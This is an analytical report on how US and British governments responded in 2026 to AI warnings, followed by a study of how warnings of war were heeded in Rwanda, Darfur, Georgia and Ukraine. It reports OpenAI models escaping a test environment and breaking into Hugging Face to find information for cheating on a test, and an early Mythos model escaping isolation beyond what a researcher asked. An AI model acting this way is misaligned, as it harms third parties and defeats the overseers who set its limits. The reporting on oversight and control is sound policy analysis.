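The British agency thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Kendall and Jarvis had recommended the same practices in a letter eight days after Anthropic's announcement, but the letter did not require anyone to adopt them. Seven months later, many organisations evidently still had not done so.

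## The alarm of September 2026 in Washington

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test, although nobody had told them to attack that company. Many members of Congress paid little attention until September, when an Anthropic researcher resigned and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone. By December, the alarm that followed had led to a voluntary agreement, a task force and a set of deadlines, but no federal law.

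### From the break-in to the resignation

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers store and share code, reported an intrusion that an autonomous AI system had carried out from start to finish. On 21 July, OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to Metz's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*. The company had been testing how well they could hack, with their guardrails lowered, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. The models got out and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for secret information that would help them cheat on the test.

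OpenAI at first treated the incident mainly as a security problem. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a running account that the company updated into September, attributed it to misalignment, meaning that the models had used methods their developers did not intend. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. A company can patch a security flaw, but misalignment may show up in a different form in the next model.

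On 28 July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders signed it. The signatories feared that automated AI research, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, could make progress too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" that progress. The number of signatories soon reached 1,324, according to the blogger Simon Willison.

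Gold described the letter as a call to slow AI down. The commentator thezvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter asked governments to prepare the means of slowing AI down, not to use them yet. A government could have funded that preparation without deciding whether a slowdown was a good idea, so an official who knew only the headlines would have thought the request much harder to grant than it was.

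State legislators reacted before most of Congress did. The sponsors of three state laws or bills called the recent incidents a "warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), dated 3 September.

Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after four months there. He wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely thought it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had 175 million views by the end of the month. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, put the risk of mass extinction in the next ten years above 10%.

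Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed on 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

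When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026, he thought even an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second might need antitrust waivers, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said within hours that they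 agreed with Amodei.

### Demands in Congress and a "hoax"

Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days of Coxon's post. Most were Democrats, but some of the boldest requests came from Republicans:

- Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI.
- Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led a Senate investigation into the Hugging Face incident.
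- Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a select committee, which would bring work on AI together in one place.
- Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
- Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on 14 September.

The next day, ten representatives from both parties wrote to the House leaders, asking them to take up AI legislation immediately. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* quotes their warning that Congress "may not receive another warning shot". Two of the ten, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, had been sceptical about new AI laws in 2024. Lieu was now sponsoring a bill to make developers build in a "kill switch", and the incident had probably partly answered his earlier question about the specific threat. Obernolte, however,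 could sign a letter about guardrails without changing his mind on licences.

Asked on 10 September whether he was concerned about AI leading to human extinction, President Trump said he was not, and that he worried about failing to "win AI". On 14 September, he called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a hoax. He compared it to warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson explained Trump's meaning to reporters the next day. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes him as saying "we've all seen this movie before", in which the media spin up a catastrophe and everyone predicts death within ten years.

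Other sceptics questioned the motives behind the alarm. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* quotes a post in which Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, called Coxon's warnings a coordinated media operation meant to bring about regulation, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, blamed the cybersecurity industry. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility.

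The sceptics had some reason for doubt. Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei had all worked at Anthropic, as had Joe Benton, a member of a safety team there who published his own reasons for leaving on 11 September. They had probably discussed the same evidence for months, so their agreement counts for less than four independent opinions would. But Coxon gave up his shares in the company when he left, so profit is an unlikely motive for his warning.

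There was also much better evidence for the break-in than for any figure on extinction. Hugging Face, the victim, had reported it, and OpenAI had admitted responsibility, although this did some damage to its reputation. An official could dismiss Hubinger's 10% as a hoax and still want to know how a company had lost control of its models.

### Why the break-in alone was not enough

People who think about AI warning shots expect them to have more effect if they are visceral, sudden, unexpected and clearly attributable to AI. Of these conditions, the Hugging Face incident met the last one best. The victim identified an AI agent as the intruder within days, the developer confirmed it, and no human criminal shared the blame.

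The incident was least convincing as a visceral event. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei acknowledged that the small economic damage made it easy to dismiss. A break-in at a code library also gives television crews nothing to film. A legislator has to follow several steps of reasoning to see why it might matter, while a parent whose child has been harmed by a chatbot can explain the danger in one sentence.

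The incident was only partly sudden and unexpected. OpenAI's disclosure came without warning, but the company's explanation changed over the following two months. Specialists had seen something similar in the spring, when Anthropic described an early version of Mythos that escaped an isolated computer after a researcher urged it to, then went further than the researcher had asked. A sceptic could also point out that OpenAI had told its models to find complex ways to attack and so should have expected them to do it.

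Coxon's resignation partly filled this gap, because a man who quits his job and gives up his shares is easier to understand than a failed test. Sanger and Volz report in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that until that week many lawmakers had thought about AI mainly because of public anger over data centres. The summer recess can't fully explain the delay, since members reacted to Coxon before they returned to Washington. Without the break-in, the resignation might have made far less impression, because Coxon would have had a prediction but no event to support it.

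Sanger and Volz compare the government's inaction with its mood after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Vice-President Dick Cheney argued that even a 1% chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon required action. Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction was more than ten times as high but did not prompt a similar response. However, Cheney's rule followed an attack that had killed thousands of people, and officials already knew what a nuclear weapon could do.

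### Four days before an election

Congress returned on 14 September. The House had four sitting days left before members went home to campaign for the 3 November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Johnson then cancelled Thursday's votes, so the recess began a day early.

Johnson planned to use some of this time for an AI bill, but it was about data centres. These had become an election issue because people blamed them for rising electricity costs, and in an August survey 75% of respondents opposed building them in their communities. House members could expect voters to ask them about local data centres in October, but probably not about botnets.

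Some proposals were also less ready than the speeches suggested. Senators from both parties were working on a bill to make companies test for catastrophic dangers and report them, but they had not published a text. Lieu's kill switch bill and a bill for national rules on advanced models already existed, but neither was close to passing, and the policy window lasted about three days.

Both parties were also divided. Luna had proposed a special session, the kind of emergency action that Johnson said would lose the race with China. Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had called self-building AI a critical red line in 2025, wanted deliberate and prudent policymaking. Among Democrats, Sanders wanted a pause and a ban, while others preferred stricter safety reviews or a duty to report risks. Many Democrats spoke of AI as a priority for 2027, when they hoped to control one or both chambers.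 Waiting made sense for a party that expected to win and write the law itself, but it meant doing nothing about the danger for several months.

AI also falls under many committees, because it affects security, jobs, energy and consumer protection. A select committee was meant to solve this. Most of Solender's sources thought the idea had wide support, though some members feared their committees would lose jurisdiction. The anonymous Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong also liked the idea, considering it a waste to have staff learn about AI when a new panel could do the work. That is sensible for one busy office, but if every office reasons the same way, nobody will study AI until the panel exists.

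Inside the administration, some officials wanted to do more about AI safety but did not want to cross Trump. Michael Garcia, who had left a senior policy post at the federal cyber agency in June, told Sanger and Volz that technology executives call the president when they dislike a planned policy, and the policy can then be changed or dropped.

### The argument about China

Johnson's claim that regulation would lose the race to China was the most common reason for doing little. It can sound like an excuse, but there is a serious argument behind it:

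1. Advanced AI will give the country that leads in it great military and political power.
2. An authoritarian government would use this power to repress its own people and coerce others.
3. China would not slow down just because the United States did, and nobody has a reliable way to check whether it had.
4. If America slowed down alone, the dangerous technology would still arrive, but a worse government would control it.
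5. A country that is ahead can afford to spend time on safety, whereas one that is behind has to hurry.

Some of the people most worried about AI accept much of this. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argued that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party because AI would soon be powerful enough for repression on an unprecedented scale. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, later said in an interview quoted in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* that being first would help America deal with the risks, including those it had not yet identified.

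The usual reply is that neither country wins if the first to build the technology cannot control it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a race with no winners and many losers, and adds that the winner-takes-all view makes conflict between the two countries more likely, possibly over Taiwan. On this view, step 4 rests on the mistaken assumption that somebody will control the technology when it arrives.

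Both sides can accept the same sum and disagree about what to put into it. Suppose that slowing down cuts the chance of losing control from r to s, but adds a chance q that China takes the lead. If losing control would do harm L and a Chinese lead would do harm H, slowing down is better when

(r − s)L > qH.

With invented figures of r = 10%, s = 6% and q = 20%, slowing down is worthwhile only if losing control would be more than five times as bad as a Chinese lead. People who expect loss of control to mean extinction will think it is that bad, but people who expect a damaging but recoverable accident will not. If an agreement with China cut q to 4%, losing control would only have to be worse than a Chinese lead. An agreement would therefore make slowing down attractive to many people who now oppose it.

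The size of America's lead also matters. Trump offered it as a reason for confidence at the end of September, when he told technology executives that the country had "a very big lead". If he is right, a modest slowdown is unlikely to hand the lead to China, and q is small. That weakens the case against pausing for a few months, but not the case against an indefinite halt, which could use up any lead.

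In his essay, Amodei tried to satisfy both sides by asking for a coordinated slowdown that would preserve the American lead. China's president, Xi Jinping, was due in Washington later in September, but when Trump mentioned the visit in his remarks on AI, he talked about the state dinner, not a possible agreement. The two governments held some talks on AI in the following weeks but had reached no agreement by 29 September, according to Pfeiffer and Huo in *Trump hosts tech executives as administration doubles down on AI*.

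### What a warning shot does to a race

Companies have a similar problem with one another. In *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, Shivam quotes Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July letter, as saying that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, suggests that a warning shot may do little to change this, because it can frighten every competitor and still leave each with the same reason to continue.

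In this example, two developers can each race or slow down. The table scores each outcome for the first developer, in invented points.

| First developer's choice | The other slows down | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

The developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gets one more point by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2 points each, though they would get 3 each by slowing down together.

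Suppose an incident convinces both developers that racing is more dangerous than they had thought. Each then loses a further d points if either races, because a runaway system would hurt them both.

| First developer's choice | The other slows down | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 1 − d |
| Race | 4 − d | 2 − d |

If the other developer races, racing is still better by one point, however large d is. The pessimistic argument is therefore right about a company that expects its rivals to keep racing. But if the other developer slows down, racing is better only when d is less than 1. With d = 2, a developer gets 3 points for keeping to an agreement and 2 for breaking it. An alarming enough incident can't stop the race by itself, but it can stabilize an agreement that would previously have collapsed, provided each side can see that the other is complying. This is a good reason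 for Amodei to have put outside evaluators first.

The second table assumes that one racer is as dangerous as two. If each racer adds its own danger, slowing down alone may be worthwhile after a bad enough shock. OpenAI acted alone that September. It paused training after its models again gained improper access to the internet, and it cancelled the release of its most advanced model. But it was dealing with faults in its own systems, which is different from letting a rival get ahead. Nvidia and Meta did not support a coordinated slowdown.

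### From "hoax" to a voluntary accord

On 29 September, fifteen days after the "hoax" post, Trump signed a voluntary safety agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The "super intelligence" in the title was Trump's new name for AI in general, because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake.

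Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Companies monitor their models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the results. The accord does not create a government auditor or set a single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and work out the standards themselves.

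On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Clayton. According to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026), its members include the vice-president and the defence and Treasury secretaries, and it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's responsibilities. The report is therefore due around the start of February 2027, three months after the elections.

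At its first meeting, on 15 October, the task force decided to commission the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to study AI's risks. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability" among the subjects. One of the council's chairs is Sacks, who had dismissed Coxon's warning as a media operation. The study could still be sound, but if it finds little danger, it may not persuade readers who already distrust the administration on AI.

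On 3 December, the six companies agreed to dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates. By the end of December, each company would form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it would bring in the controls. By the end of January 2027, each would have minimum standards for the controls and aim to have its board committee hold a first review.

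| Date | Response | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 14 September | Members of Congress demand action; Trump rejects the warning | Noticed |
| Second week of September | Hawley's Senate investigation | Process |
| 14 September | Democratic leaders promise to make AI a priority | Agenda, but only the minority's |
| 29 September | Voluntary accord | Process |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | Process |
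| 15 October | Study commissioned from science advisers | Process |
| 3 December | Dates for auditors and controls | Process |

Attention to AI risk jumped after a long quiet period, much as Jones and Baumgartner's model predicts, but no abrupt, strong measure followed. The main obstacle was a president who opposed regulation and whose party controlled both chambers. Once he wanted to be seen acting, a voluntary accord was the easiest option because it needed no vote in Congress.

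The warnings affected what the accord covers. It asks companies to keep their models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways, which fairly describes what happened at Hugging Face. Pressure on the White House had also grown in late September with news that OpenAI's systems had hacked an Australian government website. Trump had dinner with Amodei two days before the signing. But Pfeiffer and Huo describe Trump as mainly trying to convince the public that AI was good for them, and an accord with the companies' leaders also served that purpose.

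Whether the accord will make models safer depends largely on the auditors. Each company hires its own, and the companies together decide what counts as good practice. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that Scott Kupor, one of the task force's leaders, argued that audits and reports to the board have serious consequences under securities law, which can rival government oversight. Enron's auditors also worked under securities law. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a public body to inspect auditing firms, but the accord has no equivalent.

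The task force may recommend more oversight. Curi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had quietly encouraged some, including the voluntary review of new models set up in August, while Sacks and others feared that new rules would reduce competition. But even Bessent called the warnings about extinction alarmist and said the laboratories had to accept responsibility, according to Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. Under the task force's charter, the industry remains mainly responsible for managing the risks, and improvements are to be made under existing powers, so a proposal for new law would be surprising.

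### Britain takes the warning seriously, up to a point

British ministers were more polite about the warning. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that when people in the laboratories are very worried, "you have to take that seriously". Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the United Nations that frontier laboratories multiplied risk and that Britain could be an honest broker between countries. The government planned to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek common principles, according to *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026).

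Narayan also said that he was more concerned about cyberattacks and biological or chemical misuse, and that it took a good deal of reasoning to get from those to extinction. Britain had rejected Sobel's ban and had no binding measure ready. London and Washington differed mostly in tone in September, although the British government had also done three years of testing, so ministers did not have to rely only on the companies' word.

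### Who tells the government

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in, and OpenAI later disclosed its own part in it. The ten representatives complained that OpenAI took about a week to learn that its model was responsible, and that Congress could not rely on companies to choose which incidents to publish.

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. But the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and the Hugging Face break-in caused little damage. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research before they reach the market, which could include the unreleased model mainly responsible for the break-in. A voluntary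 code of practice accompanying the Act goes further, giving companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models.

The reporting deadlines in the European code and California's SB 53, which allows 15 days, start when the company becomes aware of the incident, so they cannot help during a week when the developer has not noticed what its model is doing. Amodei's embedded evaluators might help, because their job would include reporting incidents and they would not have to wait for the company to decide that one had occurred.

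The task force plans a system for laboratories to warn the government early about "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". Users get around chatbots' safeguards all the time, so officials could soon have thousands of reports and no more time to read them than before. They would need escalation criteria, or rules for deciding which reports go to someone with the power to act. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed one version, which ties early signs of new capabilities to decision points, but it focuses more on models' capabilities than on their past behavior.

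A simple rule could base the response to an incident on how far the model had got. A jailbreak would go into a monthly count. If a model left its test environment, the developer would have to tell a technical agency within a day. If it entered another organisation's systems, the agency would have to tell a minister and send its own investigators. Under this rule, a minister would have heard about the Hugging Face break-in in July, as soon as anyone knew whose model it was.

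## Warnings of war: Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine

Governments have far more experience with warnings of war than with warnings about AI, and they eventually learn which of the warnings of war were right. Researchers have used such cases to study why credible warnings go unanswered, a problem they call the warning-response gap. In *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning*, Woocher (2008) takes the term from a 1996 study by George and Holl.

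The usual explanation for the gap is that leaders lack political will. On this view, they understand the danger, but prevention costs money and may get soldiers killed, and the people it would save live abroad and can't vote for them. The standard example is Rwanda, where extremists killed about 800,000 people in 1994. Many writers say governments had early, clear warnings and chose to ignore them.

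Christoph Meyer of King's College London wondered whether the literature exaggerated the quality of the warnings and underestimated how hard it is for officials to know whom to believe, according to the college's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019). He set out with Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto to establish what the warners had actually said.

### A warning as an attempt to persuade

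*Warning about War* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) treats a warning as an attempt to persuade. The recipient has to notice it, believe it, rank it above other matters and see something useful to do about it. The book's theoretical chapter, *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy*, distinguishes between knowledge claims ("militias are arming in the capital"), relevance claims ("they plan to attack our troops") and action claims ("send 500 more soldiers this week"). A report can contain a knowledge claim without the other two.

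An invented example shows why it matters where a warning fails. Suppose officials notice 90% of a group's warnings, believe 80% of those they notice, prioritize half of those they believe, and see a workable response to a quarter of those they prioritize. They then act on 9% of the warnings (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25). If better evidence led officials to believe every warning they noticed, they would still act on only about 11%. If the group instead offered workable responses three times as often, they would act on 27%. Political will mostly affects the last two steps, so the dispute is largely about how many warnings reach them.

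The book compares four conflicts: Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003 and 2004, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. The recipients of the warnings were the United States, Britain, Germany, the UN, the EU and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. *Inside-Up Warnings within States and International Organisations* explains that Meyer and colleagues chose these six because all had committed themselves to preventing conflict, so they should have been the most likely to heed a good warning. The chapter on charities and campaign groups, *Outside-In Warnings* (2019), draws on 154 interviews with people who worked for such groups and for think tanks, 127 interviews with journalists and officials, an analysis of the groups' published warnings, and a survey of recipients.

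Their concluding chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*, names six factors that mattered most:

- how hard the conflict was to foresee
- how much the recipient had at stake politically in the country
- the ability and credibility of officials who warned from inside
- how far a small group of credible outsiders took part
- how many other matters competed for the agenda
- the policies the recipient already favoured

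Four conflicts are too few to show how much each factor contributes, even with six recipients to compare. But the list is useful because it includes failures that can occur without anyone being callous.

### Who is warning whom

*Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (Meyer, 2020) says that officials and experts live in different worlds. Experts seldom receive warnings and judge those they do receive by the evidence, while senior officials receive them all the time, usually with a request for money, and learn to look for the interest behind them. Meyer found that the most effective warners already had the recipient's trust and a good record, knew what the recipient cared about, shared the recipient's broad political outlook and were willing to take professional risks.

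De Franco calls warning "a people business" in her essay in *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention* (Zapata, Abdulshafi and colleagues, 2022). None of the governments and organisations she studied had adequate arrangements for warners and decision-makers to meet regularly and talk openly. She also thinks early warnings are overrated, because a recipient dealing with several crises may have no use for a warning that comes too soon.

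Relying on trusted people saves time, but if officials listen mainly to those who share their outlook, they will tend to discount the people most likely to notice what current policy has missed.

Appealing to the recipient's own concerns can make up for some of this. One of the most successful warnings Meyer came across described the human suffering but also explained how the conflict would affect evangelical Christian voters and the leader's chances of re-election. Recent experience helps too. Governments took preventive action in Macedonia in 2001 partly because they had just seen what happened in neighbouring Kosovo.

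Darfur, a region of Sudan, is the book's example of a successful warning. Andrew Natsios, who ran the US government's aid agency, and Mukesh Kapila, the UN's senior official in Sudan, both warned of the crisis, with success that varied over time and between organisations. *What Makes Individual Officials Persuasive Warners?* (2019) attributes their impact to credibility, repeated attempts and a willingness to try other channels when one failed. Kapila eventually risked his career by speaking on BBC radio in 2004. But fighting had begun early in 2003, so the warnings succeeded in getting officials to accept that a disaster was happening but came too late to prevent it.

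Warnings in the first half of 2008 about Abkhazia, one of Georgia's two breakaway regions, had some success with EU governments, but war broke out that August over the other, South Ossetia. A partial success like this is easy to overlook, because if diplomacy calms a region, the warning may later look like a false alarm.

### Rwanda in January 1994

The best-known warning before the genocide in Rwanda came from Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who commanded the UN peacekeepers there. On 11 January 1994, he sent a cable to the military adviser at UN headquarters in New York. An informant who trained militiamen had told Dallaire's officers that he had been ordered to register all the Tutsi in Kigali, the capital, and suspected the purpose was to exterminate them. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 people in 20 minutes. He also described a plan to kill some Belgian peacekeepers so that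 Belgium would withdraw its troops, and offered to reveal a store of weapons.

Dallaire's cable contained all three kinds of claim, including a plan to raid the weapons store within 36 hours. But its subject line was a request to protect the informant, and Dallaire added that the information might be a trap. The UN's peacekeeping department replied that a raid would exceed his mandate. It told him to take the information to Rwanda's president, whose supporters were involved, and to the Belgian, French and American ambassadors. It did not give the cable to the Security Council, which could have changed the mandate.

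Headquarters was then running missions with about 70,000 peacekeepers, and the war in Bosnia took up much of its attention. In June 1993, Somali militiamen had killed 24 Pakistani peacekeepers after an inspection of weapons stores, and 18 American soldiers had died in a battle in Mogadishu that October. Officials must have feared that seizing weapons in another African capital, on the word of one informant, would lead to similar losses.

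Dallaire's cable was unusually clear. In *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias*, Meyer and colleagues checked the sources that other writers cite as warnings of the genocide and found that most contained no warning, and that the picture they gave was more ambiguous than those writers suggest. Readers could take a report of militia training, for example, as evidence of a renewed civil war, which was a more familiar prospect than genocide. Woocher adds that earlier massacres in Rwanda had killed thousands of people. People tend to start from a known figure and adjust it too little, so even an analyst who expected the worst might have expected far fewer than 800,000 deaths.

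The case therefore supports Meyer and colleagues' account of the general supply of warnings more strongly than their account of Dallaire's cable. His superiors understood the cable well enough to answer at once, but they rejected the action he proposed and then kept the information from the body that could have authorised that action.

### Ukraine in 2014

The EU had spent years negotiating a trade and political agreement with Ukraine. Russia objected, and in August 2013 it held up Ukrainian goods at the border. Ukraine's president abandoned the agreement in November, and protesters drove him from power in February 2014. Within days, Russian soldiers were taking over Crimea, which Russia annexed in March.

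*Warning within EU Institutions and the Ukrainian-Russian Conflict of 2013–2014* (2019) reports that the conflict surprised nearly all EU policymakers. Yet some senior ministers had warned their counterparts in other member states. They based their warnings on earlier Russian actions, historical comparisons, expert knowledge and recent signs that Russia's intentions had changed. Unlike Dallaire, they could speak directly to peers who had the power to act.

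Their warnings were few and came late, and other governments suspected them of national bias. A minister whose country had once been under Moscow's rule might understand Russian methods particularly well, but colleagues could expect such a minister to be alarmed whatever Russia did. The minister's warning would therefore give them little new information, even if it was correct. AI company staff who warn about AI face the same difficulty, except that people suspect them of seeking profit or regulation.

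The ministers had little reliable intelligence to overcome this suspicion, and their message conflicted with the EU's existing policy towards Russia and Ukraine. The EU also had few people to deal with several foreign crises at once, and its diplomats were busy with Syria's civil war and talks on Iran's nuclear programme. The European Commission, which handled much of the relationship with Ukraine, was almost entirely unaware of the strategic danger, and the EU's new diplomatic service was partly unable and partly unwilling to persuade it.

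A binding response came only after Russia invaded Crimea. In March 2014 the EU imposed travel bans and asset freezes, initially on 21 people. It agreed on broad economic sanctions at the end of July, less than two weeks after a missile destroyed a Malaysian airliner over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board.

Distrust of the source and competition from other crises explain the failure to heed warnings about Ukraine in 2014 better than a lack of will does. Few officials had accepted that an invasion was likely, so most governments never got as far as deciding whether it was worth trying to prevent one.

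### Explicit warnings in Germany before 2022

Eight years later, European governments had the precedent of Crimea and much more intelligence. Germany's new government took office on 8 December 2021, when Russia was already massing troops near Ukraine and German officials were still recovering from the fall of Kabul that August. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022.

Michaels (2024), in *Caught off guard?*, examined how experts outside the German government warned of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. She gathered 220 publications and media contributions from four research institutes and 105 from four academics, all published in the four months before the invasion, and excluded those that were irrelevant, behind a paywall or otherwise unsuitable. She counted any claim about future harm as a warning. She concluded that the great majority of the warnings were timely, accurate and convincing, and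 that the government had not lacked credible warnings.

How explicit the warnings were depended heavily on the date. Michaels summarizes about 18 from before 17 December, when Russia published its demands to NATO. On a strict reading, only two called an invasion likely or imminent. Carlo Masala of the Bundeswehr University in Munich thought in mid-November that Russia would probably invade, and on 7 December the writer Edward Lucas repeated American reports of an imminent attack. Several others came close to calling an invasion likely, but some warned only that Germany's Russia policy was failing or that a new gas pipeline weakened Ukraine. On 16 December, Dumitru Minzarari expected Russia to attack if it didn't get its way, but thought a large-scale invasion very unlikely.

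From January onwards, at least eight experts said a Russian attack was likely, though some expected a limited one in the east or south. Many also said what Germany should do, such as stopping the pipeline, preparing sanctions or sending weapons. Their warnings were far more complete than most of the supposed warnings about Rwanda.

Michaels's verdict still seems a little generous. Most of the experts she interviewed had thought or hoped until the end that a full invasion would be too damaging for Russia. An official who asked them privately what they expected might have come away less worried than a reader of their articles. Michaels also left out people who mainly gave spoken commentary, including Johannes Varwick, a well-connected academic who took a more conciliatory line. She did not choose experts for their conclusions, but officials in Berlin were hearing both views.

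American and British intelligence pointed to a Russian invasion of Ukraine, but some German officials discounted it because they did not know the sources. *Der Spiegel* described a mood in which the Americans and British were seen as engaged in "massive scaremongering" while Germany and France looked for solutions. Germany's own foreign intelligence service became confident of an invasion only about two weeks before it happened. Its head, Bruno Kahl, arrived in Kyiv for talks the evening before the invasion and reportedly needed 40 hours to get out by road.

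*Blinded by Bias* (2025), a study by the Dutch think tank HCSS based on 44 interviews with senior officials, attributes such disbelief to habits of thought. For example, many Western policymakers had never experienced war and found it hard to imagine one, and they dismissed intelligence that conflicted with what they already believed. The study does not establish how large these effects were. Since the officials were explaining their own mistakes afterwards, they may also have preferred to blame bias rather than admit that the drawbacks of acting had put them off.

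### Why missed warnings look clear afterwards

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after an event, how predictable it was. Inquiries into missed warnings are especially prone to this bias because investigators start with the war and search the files for reports that pointed to it. They rarely examine countries where similar reports came in and no war followed.

Warnings are also easier to spot in old reports once the outcome is known, because a later reader goes straight to the alarming paragraph that officials at the time read among all the others. Meyer and colleagues found that most analyses of foreign countries were not presented as warnings, and that those containing a warning often hedged it or buried it in routine news. Meyer and Otto (2016) therefore argue in *How to warn* that researchers should distinguish signs of danger from actual warnings before asking why nobody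 acted.

Michaels guarded against hindsight by using only what experts published before the invasion and arranging it by date. Some hindsight remains, because she chose a crisis that ended in war. A fuller test would apply the same method to an earlier Russian build-up that ended without an invasion and count how many of the same experts had sounded equally sure.

Some refusals to act were also reasonable. Woocher's review of psychological research suggests that analysts tend to overestimate risks, partly because describing a scenario in detail makes it seem more likely. For several decades before his review, about two major armed conflicts started each year. Early-warning systems typically concentrate on about 40 fragile states, so in any one year no new war will begin in most of them. As with other rare disasters, false alarms can outnumber correct ones even if the analysts are good. Sending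 troops or cutting off trade in response to every warning would be ruinous, and an unnecessary intervention can start the conflict it was meant to prevent.

Doubt about a warning is a better reason to delay major measures than to delay simple preparations. In January 2022, German officials could reasonably have doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine and still prepared sanctions or planned how to evacuate their embassy in Kyiv. The ambassador's team got the order to leave late on 23 February, a few hours before the attack.

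### The case for blaming will and incentives

Those who still stress political will can point to the Security Council's vote on 21 April 1994, after the killing in Rwanda had started, to cut the peacekeeping force from about 2,500 to 270. Soldiers had murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers on 7 April, and Belgium had withdrawn its contingent, much as Dallaire's informant had predicted. Unclear warnings may explain much of the inaction before April, but they cannot explain the vote, because by then everyone knew a massacre was possible.

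Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the American and British governments believed their own intelligence and published some of it. Yet the most important sanctions and most of the lethal aid to Ukraine came only after Russian troops had crossed the border, as The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* points out. Governments can hold sanctions back deliberately to deter an attack, since a penalty already imposed is no longer a threat. The delay in sending weapons is harder to justify this way.

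Some recipients of warnings may benefit from the violence. Victor Okorie, also writing in Zapata and colleagues, argues that a clearer warning won't persuade a government to act if its interests favour letting atrocities continue. His example is the Nigerian civil war of the late 1960s. Britain, which had an interest in the outcome, sent a team to assess the killing of Igbo people, but he says the team stayed in Lagos and wrote a report justifying the Nigerian government's blockade.

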